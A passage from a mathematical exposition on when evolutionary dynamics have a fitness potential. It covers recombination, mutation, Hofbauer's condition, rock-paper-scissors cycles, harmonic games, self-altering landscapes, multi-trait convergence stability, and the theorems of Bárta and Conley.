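The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists for each pattern of fitnesses but doesn't give its value, so it is less helpful for a real population, where selection has a particular strength. As a rough comparison, with a selective advantage of 1% and loci on different chromosomes, recombination is 50 times as strong as selection. In humans, two loci a million DNA letters apart recombine about 1% of the time, so recombination between them is about as strong as selection with that 1% advantage. Within a single gene, recombination is usually much weaker.

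Selection on very close loci also has a potential, because with $r$ near zero whole combinations of alleles are inherited almost like single alleles. The difficult cases are those where recombination and selection have similar strengths. Even there, cycles need particular fitnesses. Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2023) note in *Selection-recombination-mutation dynamics* that, without mutation, cycles in the two-locus model that Hastings studied require strong epistasis.

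Comparing loci two at a time may be too optimistic when many of them interact. *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition from allele to genotype selection* (2009) models the combined effect of many weak interactions. Above a critical recombination rate, which depends on the strength of epistasis, loci are only weakly correlated and selection acts on separate alleles. Below that rate, the population abruptly becomes a set of competing clones and selection acts on whole genotypes. If interacting genes sit close together on the chromosome, there is also an intermediate regime in which blocks of cooperating alleles stay together. A landscape over allele frequencies would describe the population well only in the regime where selection acts on separate alleles.

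### Mutation at a single locus

Mutation can also lower mean fitness. In a population made up entirely of the fittest type, mean fitness can only fall when mutants appear. So if selection with mutation has a potential, it must be something other than mean fitness.

For one diploid locus, let $\mu_{j\to i}$ be the rate at which copies of allele $j$ turn into allele $i$. When both selection and mutation are weak, the frequencies follow

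$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i(f_i-\bar f)+\sum_{j\ne i}\left(\mu_{j\to i}\,p_j-\mu_{i\to j}\,p_i\right),$$

where $f_i=\sum_j a_{ij}p_j$ is the average fitness of allele $i$, as before. The sum counts new copies of allele $i$ that arise by mutation and subtracts the copies lost to other alleles.

Hofbauer proved that this process is a gradient in the Shahshahani metric exactly when the mutation rate depends only on the allele produced. For example, alleles A and B must mutate to C at the same rate. We can see why from the ring test. Under mutation, the effect of allele $j$'s frequency on the growth rate of allele $i$ is $\mu_{j\to i}/p_i$, so the term with $1/p_i$ is $\mu_{j\to i}/p_i$ on one side of the test and $\mu_{k\to i}/p_i$ on the other. The two sides can be equal at all allele frequencies only if $\mu_{j\to i}=\mu_{k\to i}$, and likewise for the other alleles.

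If the condition holds, call the common rate of mutation to allele $i$ simply $\mu_i$. The potential is

$$V=\frac12\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j+\sum_i\mu_i\ln p_i .$$

The first term, half of mean fitness, is the potential for selection alone. The logarithms become strongly negative when an allele that mutation can produce is very rare, so they push the population away from the edges of the state space.

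A haploid population with two types illustrates the trade-off. In this case, the first term of $V$ is mean fitness itself. Type 2's growth rate is lower by 0.01, and type 1 mutates into type 2 at a rate of 0.001, with no mutation back. Up to a constant, $V=-0.01\,p_2+0.001\ln p_2$, which is highest at $p_2=0.1$, where selection removes type 2 as fast as mutation creates it. If type 2 starts at 1% of the population, it rises to 10%. Mean fitness falls by 0.0009, but $V$ rises by 0.0014.

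With only two alleles the condition always holds, because each allele can arise from only one other. With three or more it is a severe restriction. Suppose alleles 1, 2 and 3 form a chain in which each differs from the next by one DNA letter. Allele 2 can mutate into allele 3 in one step, but allele 1 needs two mutations to become allele 3, which is far less likely. Even alleles that differ at the same letter usually fail the condition, since some letter changes are chemically easier than others. An exact potential of this kind must therefore be rare in real genes. Dawson (2017), in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems*, compares the condition to the infinitely-many-alleles model, a standard idealisation in which the parent's type does not affect the type a mutation produces.

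### Cycles driven by mutation

In Hofbauer's example of what can happen otherwise, three alleles form a ring and each mutates only to the next, at rate $\varepsilon$. Organisms with two copies of the same allele have an advantage of $s$ over those with two different alleles. This favours whichever allele is most common, because its copies are more often paired with each other, but mutation keeps turning that allele into the next one in the ring.

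| Mutation relative to selection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| $\varepsilon/s$ above 2/9 | The state spirals in to equal frequencies |
| $\varepsilon/s$ between 1/6 and 2/9 | Stable cycle, with each allele most common in turn |
| $\varepsilon/s$ below 1/6 | One allele stays common and the others stay rare |

Near equal frequencies, selection makes small displacements grow at the rate $s/3$, while mutation rotates them and makes them shrink at the rate $3\varepsilon/2$. These rates cancel at the upper boundary, $\varepsilon/s=2/9$. As $\varepsilon/s$ falls towards 1/6, the cycle takes longer and longer, until three pairs of rest points appear on it and stop it.

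These cycles are hard to reconcile with real mutation rates. At one mutation per million copies per generation, the rough human figure given earlier, $s$ would have to lie between 4.5 and 6 millionths. When the cycle first appears, one lap would take about seven million generations. Random drift would also overwhelm selection this weak in all but very large populations. By Akin's theorem, every mutation pattern that breaks Hofbauer's condition can produce cycles for some choice of fitnesses, but the example suggests they require mutation nearly as strong as selection.

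Hofbauer also doubted whether the result matters for real populations. Mutation is usually much weaker than selection, so it only slightly disturbs a process that climbs a potential. This generally shifts the rest points a little without otherwise changing the qualitative behaviour. Stable rest points on the edge move inwards because mutation keeps reintroducing the missing alleles. The process is then still gradient-like, although it has no exact potential in the Shahshahani metric. Hofbauer wanted estimates of how large mutation rates could be before the process stops being gradient-like.

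In haploid populations with fixed fitnesses, the numbers of each type obey linear equations. If every type can eventually mutate into every other, their proportions settle to a single equilibrium whatever the mutation rates are.

### Both processes at two loci

Recombination and mutation can each remove the potential, but Chakraborty and Chakraborty found that when both are present, recombination can help a potential exist. They studied two loci with two alleles each, in a diploid population where selection and mutation are both weak compared with recombination. As before, $D$ soon becomes small, and the allele frequencies $u$ and $v$ are enough to describe the state.

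In their model the process is gradient-like whenever mutations at the two loci are independent, meaning that $A_1$ mutates to $A_2$ at the same rate whether its neighbour is $B_1$ or $B_2$, and so on for the other alleles. The potential has the same form as Hofbauer's:

$$\tfrac12\bar f+\alpha_1\ln u+\alpha_2\ln(1-u)+\beta_1\ln v+\beta_2\ln(1-v),$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the rate of mutation to $A_1$, $\alpha_2$ the rate to $A_2$, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the corresponding rates for locus B. If all the rest points are hyperbolic, the original population with separate generations also converges when selection and mutation are weak enough.

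If the four combinations were treated as four alleles at one locus, they would fail Hofbauer's condition, because $A_1B_1$ arises from $A_1B_2$ by one mutation but from $A_2B_2$ only by two. Recombination restores the potential by making the loci nearly independent. Each locus can then be considered separately, and a locus with two alleles always meets the condition. The result extends to any number of loci as long as each has two alleles. The general condition for loci with more alleles is an open problem. Independence between such loci cannot be sufficient, because Hofbauer's ring of three alleles can cycle at a single locus.

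When mutations are not independent, Chakraborty and Chakraborty again find stable cycles. In their example, mutation changes $A_2B_1$ to $A_1B_1$, then to $A_1B_2$, then to $A_2B_2$ and back to $A_2B_1$, so the allele at each locus determines which way the other one mutates. Two of the steps have a rate of 0.2, measured in units of the advantage that organisms with matching alleles at both loci have over those with mixed alleles at both. The cycle appears when the rate of the other two steps falls below 0.3. Unlike the cycles without mutation, it doesn't require strong epistasis, but it does require mutation rates that are a sizeable fraction of the selective advantage.

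Independence is probably a good approximation for most pairs of genes, but not all. A mutation in a DNA repair gene, for instance, can raise the mutation rate of many other genes. This breaks the independence condition but need not produce a cycle. With the fitnesses in the example, the state can rotate around the central rest point only if each locus influences mutation at the other, which is not the case if the repair gene's own mutation rate stays the same. Chakraborty and Chakraborty are tempted to treat oscillating frequencies, under weak selection and mutation, as indirect evidence that mutations are not independent. In a wild population, you would first have to exclude more ordinary causes, such as changes in the environment or fitnesses that depend on frequency.

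## When fitness depends on the population itself

Recombination and mutation produce cycles only when they are strong enough to compete with selection. If a type's fitness depends on how common the other types are, selection can produce cycles by itself. Biologists model this with a payoff matrix, a table borrowed from game theory. Its entry $a_{ij}$ is the growth rate that individuals of type $i$ would have if everyone they met belonged to type $j$. If individuals meet at random, then

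$$f_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,p_j ,$$

and the frequencies follow the replicator equation as before.

The alleles at one diploid locus had average fitnesses of the same form, with $a_{ij}=a_{ji}$ because both alleles in an organism have that organism's fitness. Half of mean fitness was then a potential in the Shahshahani metric. In contests between animals, the table of $a_{ij}$ usually isn't symmetric, because if one animal takes food from another, the winner gains and the loser doesn't.

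### A condition on every three types

With these fitnesses, the effect of type $j$'s frequency on type $i$'s growth rate is simply $a_{ij}$. Hofbauer's test for a gradient in the Shahshahani metric therefore becomes a condition on the payoffs of every three types:

$$a_{ij}+a_{jk}+a_{ki}=a_{ik}+a_{kj}+a_{ji}.$$

According to *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (Sigmund, 1984), this holds exactly when you can make the table symmetric by adding a constant to each column. Adding $c$ to column $j$ raises every type's fitness by $c\,p_j$, which doesn't affect how the frequencies change. The potential is then half the mean fitness calculated from the symmetric table.

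The condition can also be stated in terms of loop sums. Suppose a biologist mixes types $i$ and $j$ in equal numbers and measures the difference in their growth rates, which is $\tfrac12(a_{ii}+a_{ij})-\tfrac12(a_{ji}+a_{jj})$. If the biologist adds these differences around a ring of three types, the payoffs of each type against itself cancel, leaving half the left-hand side of the condition minus half the right-hand side. The loop sum is therefore zero exactly when the condition holds. The mixtures must be equal, because if the first type of each pair made up 10% of its mixture, the loop sum could differ from zero even though a potential existed.

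With only two types there is nothing to check. Sigmund (1987), in *Game Dynamics, Mixed Strategies and Gradient Systems*, shows that a potential also exists for any number of types if each is a fixed mixture of the same two options, and payoffs depend only on how common the two options are. The sex ratio is an example. Suppose that all types have equally many offspring, that a fraction $p_i$ of type $i$'s offspring are sons, and that a fraction $m$ of all offspring are male. Every grandchild has one father and one mother, so sons bring more grandchildren than daughters when males are scarce. Measured in grandchildren, the fitness of type $i$ is proportional to

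$$\frac{p_i}{m}+\frac{1-p_i}{1-m}.$$

The population follows the Shahshahani gradient of the potential $\ln[m(1-m)]$, which is highest when half the offspring are male. But mean fitness stays constant as this potential rises, because averaging the fitness formula over the population gives $m/m+(1-m)/(1-m)=2$ for any $m$.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case that fails the condition. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, roughly as happens among side-blotched lizards and some microbes. If a win adds $w$ to an individual's growth rate, a loss subtracts $l$, and meeting one's own type changes nothing, then one side of the three-way condition is the sum of three wins and the other is the sum of three losses. The condition therefore requires $3w=-3l$, which is impossible when $w$ and $l$ are both positive, so rock-paper-scissors never has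 a potential of this kind.

Take $w=l=1$, so that each winner gains exactly what the loser loses. This is a zero-sum game. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(z-y),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=y(x-z),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=z(y-x).$$

Gains and losses cancel, so mean fitness is always zero. If the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their fitnesses are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and their frequencies change at the rates −0.05, 0.09 and −0.04. Paper spreads because rock is common. Its spread helps scissors, and later the spread of scissors helps rock.

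The proportional growth rates of the three frequencies are $z-y$, $x-z$ and $y-x$. They add up to zero, so the product $xyz$ never changes. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) also gives this result. In the example, the product stays at 0.03. The states with this product form a closed curve around the point where all three types are equally common, and the population goes round this curve forever. The frequency of rock swings between about 18% and 52%. If a win or a loss changes the growth rate by 1% per generation, a small lap around the point of equal frequencies takes about 1,100 generations.

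Because its paths are closed, this process has no potential under any metric and isn't gradient-like either. A physicist would still call it conservative, because the product stays constant. The paths no longer close when generations are separate. Sigmund's 1984 survey reports that the same game then drives the population outwards, towards the edges of the triangle of states. This happens because a finite step in the direction of a closed curve lands slightly outside it.

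### Inward and outward spirals

When wins and losses differ in size, the product changes. Adding up the growth rates again and subtracting mean fitness three times gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(xyz)=\frac{w-l}{2}\left[(x-y)^2+(y-z)^2+(z-x)^2\right].$$

The square bracket is positive unless the three types are equally common. So if wins outweigh losses and all three types are present, the product rises until the types are equally common, and the population spirals inwards. In that case the product is a strictly rising Lyapunov function, though not a potential.

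Mean fitness is now $(w-l)(xy+yz+zx)$, which is highest at the point where the spiral ends, but it can fall along the way. Let $w=2$ and $l=1$, and let rock, paper and scissors have frequencies 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Their fitnesses are 0.5, 0.9 and −0.4, so mean fitness is 0.27. Scissors is declining quickly and rock is increasing, so encounters between different strategies, which yield a net gain, become rarer. While the product $xyz$ rises at a rate of 0.0034, mean fitness falls at 0.029, so it isn't even a Lyapunov function in this game.

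If losses outweigh wins, the product falls and the population spirals outwards. Each type in turn comes close to taking over before the type that beats it spreads. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes the limit of this path as a cycle made up of the triangle's three corners and three edges. The population approaches the cycle but never settles at any point of it. The negative of the product rises strictly, so the process meets the definition of gradient-like while all three types are present. Being gradient-like therefore doesn't guarantee that a population comes to rest.

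The product also cannot rank states in which a type is missing, because it is zero in all of them. If a few paper mutants appear in an all-rock population, paper takes over. Scissors mutants can then replace paper, and rock mutants can replace scissors, which returns the population to its starting point even when wins outweigh losses. The inward spiral therefore rules out cycles only if no type disappears, which is a strong assumption in a small population.

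The six payoffs don't have to be equal in size. When meetings within a type have a payoff of zero, Hofbauer and Sigmund's criterion is that the population settles at an equilibrium with all three types if the product of the three winning payoffs is larger than the product of the three losses. If the losses have the larger product, the population spirals away from that equilibrium, and if the products are equal, every path is closed. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if a population there can resist any sufficiently small group of invaders. Whenever this holds, the product of the type frequencies, each raised to the power of its equilibrium value, is a Lyapunov function.

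With three types and pairwise payoffs, the dynamics have no limit cycles, which are isolated loops that nearby paths wind towards or away from. *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle* (2023) obtains one for rock-paper-scissors by letting payoffs depend on encounters among three individuals. With four types, pairwise payoffs can produce stable cycles, and simulations also show chaos.

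### Shared interests and conflicts

The spirals are easier to understand if we split each payoff into two parts, as Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems*, do:

$$a_{ij}=b_{ij}+c_{ij},\qquad b_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}+a_{ji}}2,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}-a_{ji}}2 .$$

Both individuals in an encounter receive the shared part $b_{ij}$. The conflict part $c_{ij}$ is what one gains at the other's expense, so it cancels when we average over the population, and mean fitness depends only on the shared parts. In rock-paper-scissors, the shared part between different types is $(w-l)/2$ and the conflict part is $(w+l)/2$ for the winner. Doubling both payoffs in the zero-sum game makes the population circle twice as fast, but mean fitness stays at zero.

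Now let $b_i=\sum_j b_{ij}p_j$ and $c_i=\sum_j c_{ij}p_j$ be the two parts of type $i$'s fitness. Substituting the replicator equation into the definition of mean fitness gives

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=2\left[\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Cov}(b,c)\right].$$

Without conflict, this reduces to the rule for one diploid locus, and mean fitness cannot fall. Mean fitness falls if conflict lets types that benefit little from shared gains win enough at others' expense. At frequencies 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the variance is 0.0081 and the covariance is −0.0225, which gives the rate of −0.029 found above.

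The population may also settle where mean fitness is below its maximum. Bratus and colleagues show this with a hypercycle, a ring of types in which each helps the next one to reproduce. Chemists proposed that self-copying molecules formed such rings early in the history of life. The example has three types, whose help has strengths of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35. The population settles at frequencies of about 0.33, 0.28 and 0.39, where mean fitness is 0.098. The maximum is 0.101, at frequencies of about 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35. A population that starts at the maximum therefore moves away from it and ends up with lower mean fitness.

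A game of pure conflict can still have a potential. Suppose each type has a fighting strength $h_i$ and the payoff to $i$ from meeting $j$ is $h_i-h_j$. One type's gain is always the other's loss, so mean fitness is always zero. But adding $h_j$ to every payoff in column $j$ gives each type $i$ a fixed fitness $h_i$, so the average fighting strength is a potential, and the strongest type takes over. To isolate the part of a game that causes circling, we also have to remove any component of the form $h_i-h_j$.

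Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, study a split that does this for games between separate players, which can stand for interacting species, each with its own list of frequencies. In a potential game, a single function changes by exactly the amount that any player gains or loses by switching options. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses from switching sum to zero at every combination of options, when added over all players and all the alternatives each could switch to while the others stay put. Every game with finitely many players and options is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game.

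For example, suppose that hosts and parasites each come in two types, and parasites can infect only hosts of the matching type. An infection gives the parasite 1 and costs the host 1. When the two match, the host would gain 1 by switching type and the parasite would lose 1. When they don't match, the host would lose 1 and the parasite would gain 1. Both totals are zero, so the game is harmonic. If $u$ is the frequency of the first host type and $p$ that of the first parasite type, then

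$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(2u-1),\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=-u(1-u)(2p-1),$$

and the product $p(1-p)u(1-u)$ stays constant. Parasites chase the common host, hosts of the other type then spread, and the two species circle without end.

Legacci and colleagues prove that all harmonic games resemble this one. A game is harmonic exactly when the replicator equation preserves volume, as measured by the Shahshahani metric, so a cloud of nearby starting states can stretch and bend but can't shrink onto an equilibrium. Some quantity also stays constant along every path, and almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often. In a potential game, by contrast, the players follow the Shahshahani gradient of the potential.

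Rock-paper-scissors within a single population fits the same scheme, because two players with the same payoffs and starting frequencies always keep the same frequencies as each other. Its conflict part is harmonic and makes the population cycle. Its shared part has the potential $\tfrac{w-l}{2}(xy+yz+zx)$, which has a maximum where the three strategies are equally common if wins outweigh losses, and a minimum there if losses outweigh wins. This explains the directions of the spirals. But the combined process doesn't always increase this potential, which is half of mean fitness and fell in the earlier example.

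### Populations that change their surroundings

Organisms also affect one another indirectly, by eating food or altering their habitat. Heyde and Mahadevan (2026), in *Self-propelled evolution on regenerating landscapes*, model this by giving the landscape an equation of its own. Let $u_i$ be the fitness of type $i$, which we can think of as the supply of the food it eats, and let the $u_i$ add up to one. Then

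$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i(u_i-\bar f),\qquad \frac{du_i}{dt}=-\varepsilon\,u_i(p_i-\bar f),\qquad \bar f=\sum_i p_iu_i .$$

The first equation is the replicator equation. The second describes a type's food, which runs down when the type is common and recovers when it is rare. The number $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly the environment responds. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, fitnesses are fixed and mean fitness is a potential.

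Otherwise, mean fitness changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sigma^2-\varepsilon\,\omega^2,\qquad \omega^2=\sum_i u_i(p_i-\bar f)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in fitness. This is Fisher's division of the change in mean fitness, with selection's part first and the change in the environment second. Mean fitness falls whenever $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\sigma^2/\omega^2$.

Suppose there are two types, the first makes up 80% of the population, the fitnesses are 0.6 and 0.4, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The first type is still spreading, at a rate of 0.032, because it is still the fitter one. But its fitness is falling at 0.072, since so many individuals share its food. The variance in fitness is 0.0064 and $\omega^2$ is 0.0864, so mean fitness falls at a rate of about 0.037. Later the first type's fitness drops below the second's, the second type spreads, and the first type's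 food recovers. The quantity

$$\varepsilon\ln[p(1-p)]+\ln[u(1-u)]$$

stays constant throughout, where $p$ and $u$ are the frequency and fitness of the first type. The population and its environment therefore go round a closed curve. With three types the motion can be chaotic.

Heyde and Mahadevan also simulate populations with continuous traits. In one run, with $\varepsilon=0.001$, a population with two traits starts on the side of a broad hill of resources and climbs towards the peak by time 2. By time 70 it has consumed enough of the resources to create new slopes, and is circling outwards. By time 360 it has made many loops, switching irregularly between clockwise and anticlockwise motion. The population always climbs the local slope, but its presence changes that slope. They compare this to walking on a Penrose staircase, a drawing of an impossible closed flight of stairs that goes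 up at every step.

A population moves even when the fitness landscape starts out flat. A population clustered around one trait value depletes the landscape most where it is densest, which leaves higher fitness on both sides. It then splits into two groups that move in opposite directions, each depleting the landscape behind it. Their speed grows roughly as the square root of $\varepsilon$ until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.4, then declines because the groups exhaust their surroundings too quickly.

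The model leaves out mutation and drift, so the travelling groups depend on individuals with extreme traits being present from the start, at very low density. It also assumes that individuals compete for food only with others that have exactly the same traits. The loops also depend on modelling the population in detail. Heyde and Mahadevan derive a simpler model that tracks only the population's average and spread and the local height, slope and curvature of the landscape, and they prove that the average in this model always moves towards the same side, so it cannot circle.

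This population cycles with nothing outside the system driving it, unlike the trait that followed the climate. If we count the environment as part of the state, the combined process follows a single fixed rule. For two types, this larger process cannot have a potential, because its paths are closed. When $\varepsilon=1$, its equations are the same as those for the hosts and parasites, with food in place of the host.

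In Heyde and Mahadevan's model, adding the environment to the state doesn't restore even a strictly rising Lyapunov function, and this holds for any finite number of types. With finitely many types, their equations are a case of the two-population games that Hofbauer and Sigmund analyse, in which one side's gains are proportional to the other's losses. The dynamics of these games conserve a quantity, and they preserve volume after a change of speed along the paths. Almost every path therefore keeps returning close to its start, so no continuous function can rise strictly along it.

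Other kinds of feedback still allow a potential. In his 1984 survey, Sigmund considers types that slow their own growth as they become common but otherwise don't affect each other, so that $f_i=g_i(p_i)$. Each type's food supply depends only on its present frequency, so the environment has no separate state. The three-way test involves only the effects of types on one another, which are all zero here, so a potential exists. It is the sum over types of the area under $g_i$ from 0 to $p_i$.

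This potential can still differ from mean fitness. Suppose that one type depletes its food as it spreads, so its growth rate is $1-p$ when its frequency is $p$, while the other type's growth rate is always 0.5. Mean fitness is highest at $p=1/4$, where it is 0.5625. But the first type still grows faster than the second there, so it spreads until $p=1/2$, and mean fitness drops to 0.5 even though the potential keeps increasing.

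### Several traits at once

When mutations can change several traits, the direction of evolution depends partly on which mutations happen to arise. Suppose all members of a population share a list of traits $x$, and a rare mutant has a slightly different list $y$. The selection gradient $g(x)$ lists the slopes of the mutant's growth rate with respect to each of its traits, at $y=x$. The mutant spreads if its change, $y-x$, points at less than 90° to $g(x)$, and many different changes meet this condition.

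Leimar (2001), in *Evolutionary Change and Darwinian Demons*, explores how much difference this could make by imagining a demon that chooses which mutations arise but has no influence on selection. With one trait, the demon can only change the speed of evolution. With several traits and a fixed landscape, it can choose the route and perhaps the peak, but every successful mutation still goes uphill. The same is true if $g$ always points along the gradient of a single function, even if their lengths differ. When no such function exists, it is hard to see what would limit the demon.

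Leimar's example concerns trees with two traits, the size of the crown ($x_1$) and the height of the trunk ($x_2$). Larger crowns produce more seeds, taller trunks help a tree to compete with its neighbours, and investing in either reduces survival. The selection gradient is

$$g=(2-x_1-x_2,\ \ 1-x_2),$$

which is zero at $(1,1)$. Taller trunks weaken selection for large crowns, but crown size has no effect on selection for height. The two cross-derivatives, −1 and 0, are unequal, so $g$ is not the gradient of a potential.

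In Leimar's simulations, populations reach the equilibrium at $(1,1)$ both when they follow the selection gradient and when mutations point in random directions. But if every successful mutation points 84° clockwise from the selection gradient, the population spirals outwards, even though selection favours each mutation slightly. Its distance from the equilibrium grows about fifteenfold per lap. Leimar shows that a demon could take these trees from any state except $(1,1)$ to any other state and back by choosing only mutations that selection favours.

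An equilibrium is absolutely convergence stable if every gradual path of favoured mutations that starts nearby leads to it. In *Multidimensional convergence stability*, Leimar (2009) proves that this requires the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at the equilibrium to be symmetric, which is the ordinary derivative test applied at one point. With two or more traits, the matrix is symmetric only if the traits don't affect selection on each other or do so in a very special way. Leimar concludes that equilibria with several traits generally lack this stability, except in simplified models. Kisdi and Geritz (2016) found a class of exceptions, in which as many types coexist as the environment can support and the combination is evolutionarily stable.

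Real mutations aren't coordinated in this way, so Leimar also defines a weaker property. An equilibrium is strongly convergence stable if the population reaches it from nearby under any pattern of genetic covariances that stays constant or changes slowly. A sufficient condition is that $\xi^{\mathsf T}J\xi$ is negative for every displacement $\xi$ from the equilibrium, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The trees meet this condition. Near such an equilibrium, traits that follow Lande's equation with a fixed covariance matrix $G$ have the Lyapunov function $-\xi^{\mathsf T}G^{-1}\xi$. This function contains $G$, so its ranking of trait values depends on the covariances.

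Leimar found that far more equilibria are strongly stable than absolutely stable. The condition is still demanding, but Geritz, Metz and Rueffler (2015), in *Mutual invadability near evolutionarily singular strategies for multivariate traits*, report that most published multi-trait models of this kind appear to satisfy it.

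## Landscapes that can be built when no exact potential exists

Leimar's trees settle at their equilibrium although their selection gradient has no potential, so failing the derivative test doesn't mean that a population cycles. The simplest example is the spiral from the earlier table of motions, with velocity $(-x-y,\ x-y)$. Its curl is 2, but the function $L=-(x^2+y^2)/2$ still increases along it at the rate $x^2+y^2$. The state moves at 45° to the direction in which $L$ increases fastest, and each full turn brings it about 535 times closer to the origin.

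### A metric made to fit

Selection with fixed fitnesses also failed the ordinary derivative test, but it passed once we measured steps by the Shahshahani metric. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved a similar result in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*. A strict Lyapunov function is a smooth function that rises at a positive rate as the process runs, except at rest points. Away from those points, any process with such a function follows its gradient under some metric.

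Bárta constructs such a metric in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*. At each state, we choose the metric so that the direction of motion is perpendicular to every direction in which $L$ stays constant, and the squared length of the velocity equals the rate at which $L$ rises. Under any metric, $L$ rises most steeply perpendicular to the directions in which it stays constant, so the process now follows the gradient of $L$ in both direction and speed.

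For the spiral at (1,0), the velocity is (−1,1) and the level direction is (0,1). The new squared length of a small step $(a,b)$ is $2a^2+2ab+b^2$, which gives 1 for the velocity, as required. The same formula holds all along the x-axis, but on the y-axis the construction gives $a^2-2ab+2b^2$. A step of one unit to the right therefore has a squared length of 2 on the x-axis and 1 on the y-axis, however close to the origin. Since the axes meet at the origin, no single value at the origin can fit both.

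Choosing a different metric or Lyapunov function wouldn't turn a spiral into a gradient flow whose metric is continuous at the rest point. Very close to that point, a continuous metric is almost constant, and stretching the axes turns a constant metric into ordinary length. The stretched path would still spiral, which an ordinary gradient flow can't do. Bárta's proof covers every twice-differentiable Lyapunov function.

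The metric is far from unique, because it depends on both the Lyapunov function and the metric from which the construction starts. So if we know only that a process is a gradient under some metric, we know little more than that it has a strict Lyapunov function. We learn more if the process is a gradient under the Shahshahani metric, because we can write that metric down before we know any fitnesses.

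Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, work out when a metric can cover the rest points too. They also discuss a result that applies directly to mutation. Suppose that every allele can eventually mutate into every other. Mutation alone then takes the allele frequencies $p_i$ to an equilibrium $\pi_i$, and the relative entropy

$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{\pi_i},$$

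a measure of the distance from equilibrium, falls all the way. The negative of this quantity is therefore a Lyapunov function. Mutation follows its gradient under some metric, rest point included, exactly when the mutation rates satisfy

$$\pi_i\,\mu_{i\to j}=\pi_j\,\mu_{j\to i}\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j .$$

This condition, called detailed balance, means that at equilibrium as many copies of allele $i$ turn into allele $j$ as copies of $j$ turn into $i$.

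Hofbauer's ring, in which each of three alleles mutates only to the next, fails the condition because mutation goes only one way around it. Without selection, its allele frequencies spiral in towards equality. The chain of three alleles meets the condition, because at equilibrium the flow of mutations across each link must be equal in both directions. But the chain failed Hofbauer's test for the Shahshahani metric, so mutation along it is a gradient only under some other metric. Selection is a gradient under the Shahshahani metric, so selection and mutation together need not be a gradient under either metric, and Akin's theorem on cycles still applies to the chain.

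### Conley's theorem

Bárta's theorem starts from a Lyapunov function, but many processes lack a strict one. In 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley proved a theorem that also covers those processes. As Norton (1995) states it in *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems*, any flow on a compact space splits into a chain recurrent part and a gradient-like part. "Compact" means roughly that the space is bounded and includes its edges, which is true of the possible frequencies in a population.

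A state is chain recurrent if you can return to it by following the process for a while, making a tiny jump, following the process again, and so on, however small the jumps have to be. The waits between jumps can't be too short, or the jumps would carry the state along by themselves. Conley allowed these jumps as errors because equations describe some processes only roughly, and he gave the fluctuation of animal populations as an example.

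Norton illustrates the idea with points moving on a circle that has rest points at the top and bottom. Suppose all the other points move anticlockwise. Each stops at the next rest point, so none returns to its start. But tiny jumps past the rest points would let them go all the way round, so every point on the circle is chain recurrent. If instead the points on both sides move up from the bottom to the top, tiny jumps can't bring them back down, and only the two rest points are chain recurrent.

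In rock-paper-scissors, the edges of the triangle of states are like the circle with anticlockwise motion. At each corner, a few mutants of the type that beats the current one arrive, and this tiny jump sets the population moving again.

Conley's theorem also gives a complete Lyapunov function, which rises strictly outside the recurrent part and is constant along every path inside it. Lewis (2025), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, defines it so that two recurrent states have the same height exactly when the process, helped by tiny jumps, can go from each to the other. Lewis's function falls, so its sign is reversed here. Lewis proves that such functions exist for models with separate generations and for models in continuous time.

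If wins outweigh losses in rock-paper-scissors, the product of the three frequencies is a complete Lyapunov function. The recurrent states are the edges of the triangle, where the product is zero, and the centre, where it is 1/27. The product ranks the states in between. If wins and losses are equal, the population follows closed curves, and tiny jumps can take it from any curve to the next. Every state is then recurrent, so a complete Lyapunov function must give them all the same height.

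*α-Rank* (2019) gives the same result for matching pennies, which has the structure of a host-parasite contest. One recurrent component fills the whole state space. In a coordination game, where both players gain by making the same choice, the only recurrent states are five rest points.

In two-player zero-sum games, the recurrent component where play ends up can be found from a graph, without solving the replicator equation. The graph has a point for each combination of options and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that the group of points that the arrows enter but never leave determines this component. For hosts and parasites, the arrows form a ring through all four combinations, so the component is the whole square of states.

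Conley's theorem shows that, in the same model, a population may climb from some states and circle in others. By itself, it doesn't determine whether a population climbs, because the recurrent part could be a single rest point or the entire space. It also doesn't describe the motion inside the recurrent part, which can be chaotic.

### Random drift and detailed balance

In a finite population, drift makes small random changes every generation. These can move the population downhill, so no function of its state rises along every path. But some states are more likely than others in the long run, and we can use these probabilities as the heights of a landscape.

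In *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Sella and Hirsh (2005) found that certain models of evolution match models of heat exactly. The match requires mutations to be so rare that the population nearly always consists of a single type, which can be treated as the population's state.

Kimura worked out how often a mutant takes over. In a population with $N$ copies of the gene, a single new mutant whose growth rate is higher by $s$ replaces all the others with probability

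$$\frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}} .$$

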